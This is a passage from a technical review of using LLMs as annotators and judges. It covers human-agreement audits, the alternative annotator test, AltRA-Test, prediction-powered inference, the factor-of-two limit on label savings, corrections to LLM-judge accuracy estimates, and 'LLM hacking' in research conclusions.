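The filters clearly found bad labels. People agreed with 88 of the 104 labels that the filters kept but only 22 of the 46 they rejected. This is a better comparison than agreement before and after filtering, for which the 95% intervals overlap (66% to 80% and 76% to 90%). Nearly all the improvement came from the first LLM, since people agreed with eight of the ten labels that only the second LLM rejected.

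People supported the label in those 22 rejected pairs, but an LLM did not. Removing the pairs makes the test easier for evaluators that share the filters' mistakes.

Chang and colleagues tested 25 prompted LLMs on 1,000 filtered pairs, which cost $23.63 to produce. Claude Opus 5 did best, giving the higher score to the labelled winner in 85.1% of pairs. Since only about 85% of the labels match the human majority, an LLM that always agreed with that majority would also score about 85%. The test can therefore identify weak evaluators, but it can't reliably rank the best ones by their agreement with people.

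Ties affected the results too, because Chang and colleagues counted every tie as a mistake. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 69.5%, but 23.4% of its pairs were ties. It got about 91% of its untied pairs right, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5 on its own untied pairs. These two subsets differ in difficulty, but the gap between the models' main scores seems to come largely from Gemini's coarser scoring.

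### Audits with newer LLMs

The best 2026 results come from tasks with explicit rules. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked agents' work against detailed rubrics and agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded how research papers describe their human annotation. Its agreement with people was 79.9%, about the same as the 79.2% agreement between people.

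Differences between tasks persist. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes 541,000 judgements by 21 LLMs on three benchmarks. Some LLMs moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, which supports JUDGE-BENCH's advice to validate a labeller on the task at hand. Some LLMs also gave very consistent answers while strongly favouring one position. Consistency alone doesn't make an LLM a useful labeller, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

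LLMs also still struggle with expert judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, found that an LLM's grades for a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from the examiners'.

Some LLMs still rank outputs much better than they score them. For *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two people and three LLMs rated 73 claims from 1 to 5. The table compares each with the first annotator:

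| Rater | Spearman's rho | Krippendorff's alpha | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.72 | 0.71 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 19% |

GPT-5 was nearly as close to the first annotator as the second annotator was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher scores than people did but ranked the three tested systems in the same order. This result shows more clearly than Judge's Verdict why correlation and agreement need separate tests.

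LLMs may also share mistakes. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether answers followed the norms of research integrity. Their kappa was 0.94 with each other, but 0.86 and 0.87 with the majority label of three people. The first figure covers about 20,500 answers and the other two a sample of about 1,000, so some of the difference may come from the sample. People agreed least, both with each other and with the LLMs, on prompts that disguised a request for misconduct.

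Even a newer LLM that agrees well with human labels overall can err in one direction. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with the majority of human annotators on 30 questions. Gemini and the majority disagreed about completeness seven times, and Gemini was stricter every time. If both directions were equally likely, all seven disagreements would go the same way about 1.6% of the time. Gemini graded against the exact wording of its criteria, while the annotators considered whether the answer was useful in practice. An evaluator trained on Gemini's labels could learn this strictness.

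## Tests and corrections for replacing human labels

A developer can collect a small set of human labels to test whether an LLM can replace human annotators for a task. If the LLM fails the test, the developer can still estimate averages from its labels and use the human labels to correct the bias.

### The alternative annotator test

People disagree with each other, so an LLM that sometimes disagrees with them may still be as good as another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether an LLM represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. They recommend having at least three annotators label the same 50 to 100 items. The test has six steps:

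1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how close the LLM's label and the left-out person's label are to the labels of everyone else. For categories, closeness is the share of identical labels. For ratings, it is the root mean squared difference, where smaller is closer.
3. Calculate P_LLM, the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, and P_person, the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
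4. Test whether P_LLM is significantly greater than P_person − ε, where ε is a margin that allows for the LLM's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the p-values for multiple tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the corrected result is significant. The LLM passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have rated 100 summaries. Ann gave the first one 3 stars, Ben gave it 4, Cara gave it 5 and the LLM gave it 4. With Ann left out, the LLM's root mean squared difference from Ben and Cara is 0.71 and Ann's is 1.58, so the LLM is closer on this summary. Here are invented totals for all 100:

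| Person left out | LLM closer | Person closer | Tie | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 15 | 65 | < 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Ben | 16 | 18 | 66 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Cara | 12 | 22 | 66 | 0.043 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from a one-sided t-test:

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

Each summary scores 1 if the person is closer, −1 if the LLM is closer and 0 for a tie. The average of these scores, d, equals P_person − P_LLM, and their standard deviation is s. For Cara, d is 0.10 and s is 0.577, so with a margin of 0.2, t is −1.73 and the p-value is 0.043.

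That would normally count as significant, but running three tests raises the chance of a false positive. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as these do. With three tests and a 5% false discovery rate, the thresholds for the smallest, middle and largest p-values are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Ann's and Ben's p-values are below their thresholds but Cara's is not, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the LLM passes.

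With a margin of 0.1, only Ann's p-value is low enough, so the winning rate drops to 1/3 and the LLM fails, although the labels are the same. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because an LLM saves more money when it replaces an expert. With these margins, an LLM can pass even if it is a slightly worse annotator than the people it replaces. Developers should choose the margin before they see the results.

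To compare several LLMs, Calderon and colleagues average P_LLM over the annotators instead of using the winning rate, which can take only four values with three annotators. The average is the probability that the LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. In the example it is 0.82, but most of that comes from ties.

### Which tasks pass

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten data sets, using six LLMs from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. These are some of the results without examples in the prompt:

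| Task | Annotators | Margin | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings from the text of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 students | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
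| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

The two tasks on which every LLM failed are the ones most like labelling data for an evaluator. MT-Bench is a weak test, though, because most of its items had only two annotators, so leaving one out leaves a single person as the standard. When Calderon and colleagues tested each SummEval quality separately, most of the LLMs passed for coherence and relevance. In repeated samples of 100 ratings, adding four rated examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on SummEval from 0 to 0.77, probably because the examples showed it how the experts used the scale.

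The consistency ratings in SummEval show a flaw in the test. The experts' majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries, so an LLM that always answered 5 would tie with the left-out expert on most of them. The expert could then lead by only about 11 percentage points, which is within the margin, and the LLM would pass. Its labels would be useless for training an evaluator, because good and bad summaries would get the same rating. Mistral 7B, which gave mostly 5s, passed for consistency, even though its Pearson correlation with the experts over all four qualities was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also describe a version of the test that uses ranks instead of ratings, which suits developers who only need outputs in the right order.

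Even without this flaw, passing the test does not guarantee good training data, because the test measures the size of the errors on each item and does not detect whether they follow a pattern. In the earlier constructed example, people's labels were unbiased with a noise variance of 2. Suppose the LLM's labels have a bias of 0.5 towards length and a noise variance of 1. The LLM's errors then have a total variance of 1.25, so its labels are usually closer to true quality than one person's, and it would pass given enough items. But an evaluator trained on more than 2,000 human labels would outperform one trained on any number of the LLM's labels.

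### When people disagree strongly

If Ben and Cara often disagree, whether Ann or the LLM is closer to them depends largely on luck. The results then vary so much that even a good LLM is unlikely to pass. Almaghout and colleagues note this problem as a caveat to their own comparison of LLM and human translation annotations. A failure may therefore be due to unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators rather than a poor LLM.

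Disagreement can also make the test too easy to pass. When annotators are unreliable and have many categories to choose from, the LLM and the left-out person often both differ from everyone else, which counts as a tie. If 90 of 100 items are ties, the person can lead by at most 10 percentage points, so an LLM could do worse than the person on all ten other items and still pass with a margin of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues recommend using a smaller margin in such cases and reporting how well the annotators agreed. They also warn about a version of the test that compares an LLM with non-experts by how closely each matches one expert. Researchers could make the LLM look good by choosing weak non-experts, and no statistical procedure can fully prevent that.

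Many data sets cannot meet the test's requirement that the same people label all the items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws items at random, with replacement, and picks three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than

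0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the LLM may lower it by up to 0.04. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 data sets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and data set with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompt. On SummEval, swapping in its label raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra's label lowered it to 0.54. A task can be hard for LLMs even when humans agree strongly. No LLM passed on a data set about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's label lowered it to 0.57.

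One image data set had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test's results were right. Nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

This test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. If the human alpha is 0.05, the allowed drop is 0.095, which is larger than the alpha itself. In simulations, an LLM that labelled at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

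### Tasks with no single right rating

Sometimes people disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Even annotators who have the same view of an item can give different ratings if the instructions make each of them choose only one.

Choosing an LLM labeller by how often it matches human labels can favour the worse one when several ratings are acceptable. Suppose people rate the politeness of 100 answers. Everyone would accept either 3 or 4 stars for each answer, but people choose 3 stars 80% of the time and 4 stars otherwise. One LLM gives every answer 4 stars, so it matches a person's label only 20% of the time, although all its ratings are acceptable. Another gives 3 stars to 80 answers and 1 star to the other 20. A fifth of its ratings are wrong,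 but it matches the person's label 64% of the time if its choices are unrelated to theirs. Asking people to mark every rating they would accept would avoid this mistake.

Groups of people can also have different views, which a test on the whole pool can hide. Omar and colleagues examined safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing the annotators into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four LLMs passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of their test, which an LLM fails if it raises agreement too much. That version suits research on the range of opinion, because an LLM that always gives the majority view would hide that range.

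### Prediction-powered inference

An LLM's labels can be useful even if they are biased, provided that people label some of the same outputs. Prediction-powered inference uses that human sample to remove the bias from an average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, credit the framework to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and note that Chaganty and colleagues proposed an equivalent method in 2018. In its simplest form:

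estimate = average LLM label on N outputs + average of (human label − LLM label) on n other outputs

Suppose an LLM rates 10,000 of a system's summaries and gives them an average of 4.6 stars. People and the LLM both rate another 100. The human average on these is 3.9 and the LLM's is 4.5, so the LLM's ratings are 0.6 stars too high on average. The corrected estimate of the system's average human rating is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0 stars.

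This estimate is more precise than the human average of 3.9 alone. The LLM gave the 100 summaries a slightly lower average than the 10,000, which suggests that the 100 were slightly worse than usual, and the estimate adjusts for that difference. Suppose human and LLM ratings both have a standard deviation of 1 and their Pearson correlation, r, is 0.8. The standard error is 0.10 with the human ratings alone and 0.064 with the correction.

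If the correlation is low, the simple version can be worse than ignoring the LLM. With equal standard deviations, this happens when r is below 0.5. A weight, w, solves the problem:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (LLM average on the N outputs − LLM average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version and a weight of 0 ignores the LLM. When LLM labels are abundant, the best weight is r times the standard deviation of the human labels divided by that of the LLM labels. In the example the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.9 + 0.8 × (4.6 − 4.5) = 3.98. The variance of this estimate is 1 − r² times the variance of the human average, so n human labels are worth as much as

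n / (1 − r²)

human labels without the LLM:

| Pearson's r | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A correlation of 0.8 therefore multiplies the effective size of the human sample by 2.8, and a correlation of 0.5 by only 1.3. These figures assume far more LLM labels than human ones. If the LLM had rated only 100 additional summaries, the 100 human labels would be worth 147 at r = 0.8. Adding LLM labels without limit does not help much, because the human sample still determines how precisely the developer knows the bias.

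A high Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho does not show how large the gain will be. In the five-summary example from the section on rank correlations, raising the evaluator's scores to the tenth power left tau and rho unchanged but lowered Pearson's r from 0.93 to 0.76, which reduces the multiplier from about 7.3 to 2.4. The developer could recover most of the loss by learning how the LLM's scores map onto human ones, but that also requires human labels.

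How much LLM labels add to a human sample depends on their correlation with human labels on a single system's outputs. A tau of 0.9 between two rankings of systems doesn't show how high that correlation is. GPT-4o's scores for Chinese-to-English translations had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with human scores, which would multiply the effective size of a human sample by 1.2. Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.88 when it compared answers with references, which would multiply it by 4.4. Both correlations come from data that may mix several systems, so the gain for a single system could be smaller.

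Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual labels, so an evaluator trained on the LLM's 10,000 ratings would still learn any preference for long summaries in those ratings. In principle, a developer could correct the training loss in the same way, by adding the loss on human labels minus the loss on LLM labels, averaged over the shared sample. None of the labeller comparisons in earlier sections used this correction.

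### The factor-of-two limit

The gain is smallest when developers evaluate a new model that may be better than the LLM judging it, which is also when they would most like to save human effort. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this situation an LLM can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it judges.

Their proof makes four assumptions:

- Each output has a true score of 0 or 1, and the LLM also gives it a 0 or 1.
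- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any model.
- The LLM's verdicts match the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model earns a 1.

Under these assumptions r² is at most 0.5, so 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the weighted estimate above has the lowest variance of any unbiased method when both scores are binary, so no other unbiased method can exceed this limit.

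Even 90% agreement can leave the multiplier below 2. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and an LLM's verdicts are also right on 900. In the best case, the LLM rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, so r is 0.67 and the multiplier is 1.8. If the LLM instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, its verdicts have no overall bias, but r is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.25.

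Using the LLM judge's verdicts without correction can be much worse. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers and a group of models that are right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. Each additional correct answer disagrees with the judge, so the judge's labels rank these models in reverse order of accuracy.

In experiments with multiple-choice questions, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no improved the results, but the multiplier stayed below 2 for models as good as the judge.

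The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the LLM makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain rises to 4. Reference answers or plentiful data for training a specialised evaluator can make judging easier. Choosing which outputs people label, instead of sampling at random, might also help somewhat, although Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the outputs into groups rarely raised the gain above 2 for the newest models.

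Comparisons between two similar models usually fall outside the proof, because each model wins only about half the time and the LLM agrees with people more often than that. The gain is still modest. If both models win equally often under human and LLM labels, r is 2 × agreement − 1. At 80% agreement, r is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.6. The multiplier passes 2 only when agreement exceeds about 85%.

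The limit is about measuring a model's score. It does not restrict how many human labels LLM labels can save in training an evaluator.

### Reporting results based on LLM verdicts

When verdicts are simply "correct" or "incorrect", a developer can also correct the result using the LLM's error rates. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, q₁ the share of correct outputs that the LLM accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. The LLM will then accept a share of

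accepted = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

which rearranges to

θ = (accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.8. A system with a true accuracy of 60% then appears to be 62% accurate, and one with a true accuracy of 90% appears to be 83% accurate, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that uncorrected results overstate accuracy when the true value is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 67% here, and understate it when the true value is higher.

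The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, and errors in these estimates matter more as the LLM's labels get closer to random guesses. The correction needs enough human labels to reliably reduce bias, and many more to give a precise estimate. If both rates equal q, the number needed to reliably reduce bias grows with 2q/(2q − 1)², which is about 3 when q is 0.9 and 110 when q is 0.55.

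Measuring the LLM's error rates once and using them for every system can make a comparison worse. Suppose two systems are both right 70% of the time, but the second one's wrong answers are more convincing. The LLM accepts 90% of correct answers from either system, but it rejects 80% of the first system's wrong answers and only 60% of the second's, so it accepts 69% of the first system's answers and 75% of the second's. Correcting both with the average rejection rate of 70% gives 65% and 75%, which widens the gap from 6 points to 10 even though the systems are equally accurate.

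*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found this pattern in real data. On engineering questions with Mistral Large as the judge, both the uncorrected comparison and the one with shared error rates substantially exaggerated the difference between two models. Some uncorrected comparisons on other subjects were accurate, but only because the judge happened to misjudge both models by the same amount. Measuring error rates separately for each model avoids relying on this coincidence, but it multiplies the number of human labels needed.

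Other methods from 2026 build the correction into the analysis. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's error rates when estimating a model's score, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrects the judge's bias when using pairwise comparisons to find the best few items. With a Llama judge and 120 comparisons, choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51, correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Better sampling helped little without the correction because additional comparisons only made a wrong ranking more precise.

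Correcting for a known bias requires care when the feature involved is partly related to quality, as length often is. Removing the whole effect of length from an LLM's ratings would also remove some of the difference in quality. A developer needs human labels to separate the bias from the quality difference.

### LLM hacking

Label errors can also lead to false research findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines "LLM hacking" as reaching wrong conclusions, by accident or on purpose, because of the researcher's choice of LLM, prompt or settings.

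In one study, 18 LLMs produced 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks. The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels. Labels from the largest LLMs led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest did so about 50% of the time. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The error rate approached 70% where the human result was close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

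More accurate LLMs led to fewer wrong conclusions, but accuracy explained only 8% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could account for. The task explained 21% and the style of prompt less than 1%. How well people agreed on a task did not predict the risk of wrong conclusions. The LLMs they tested are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but small biases in the labels could still distort small differences between groups.

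A researcher who wanted a particular result could have tried the available LLMs and a few rewordings of each prompt until one combination gave it. This would have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects. A developer who tries several labelling prompts and reports the one under which a new evaluator outperforms its rival may also report a false result, even without meaning to mislead. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the LLM and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

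Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added LLM labels without a correction. This is probably partly because such a small sample rarely produces a significant result of any kind. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues' results support testing on human labels alone when claiming that a new evaluator is better than an old one. If missing a real improvement would be the worse mistake, or human labels are unavailable, they suggest choosing the LLM carefully and considering a correction.
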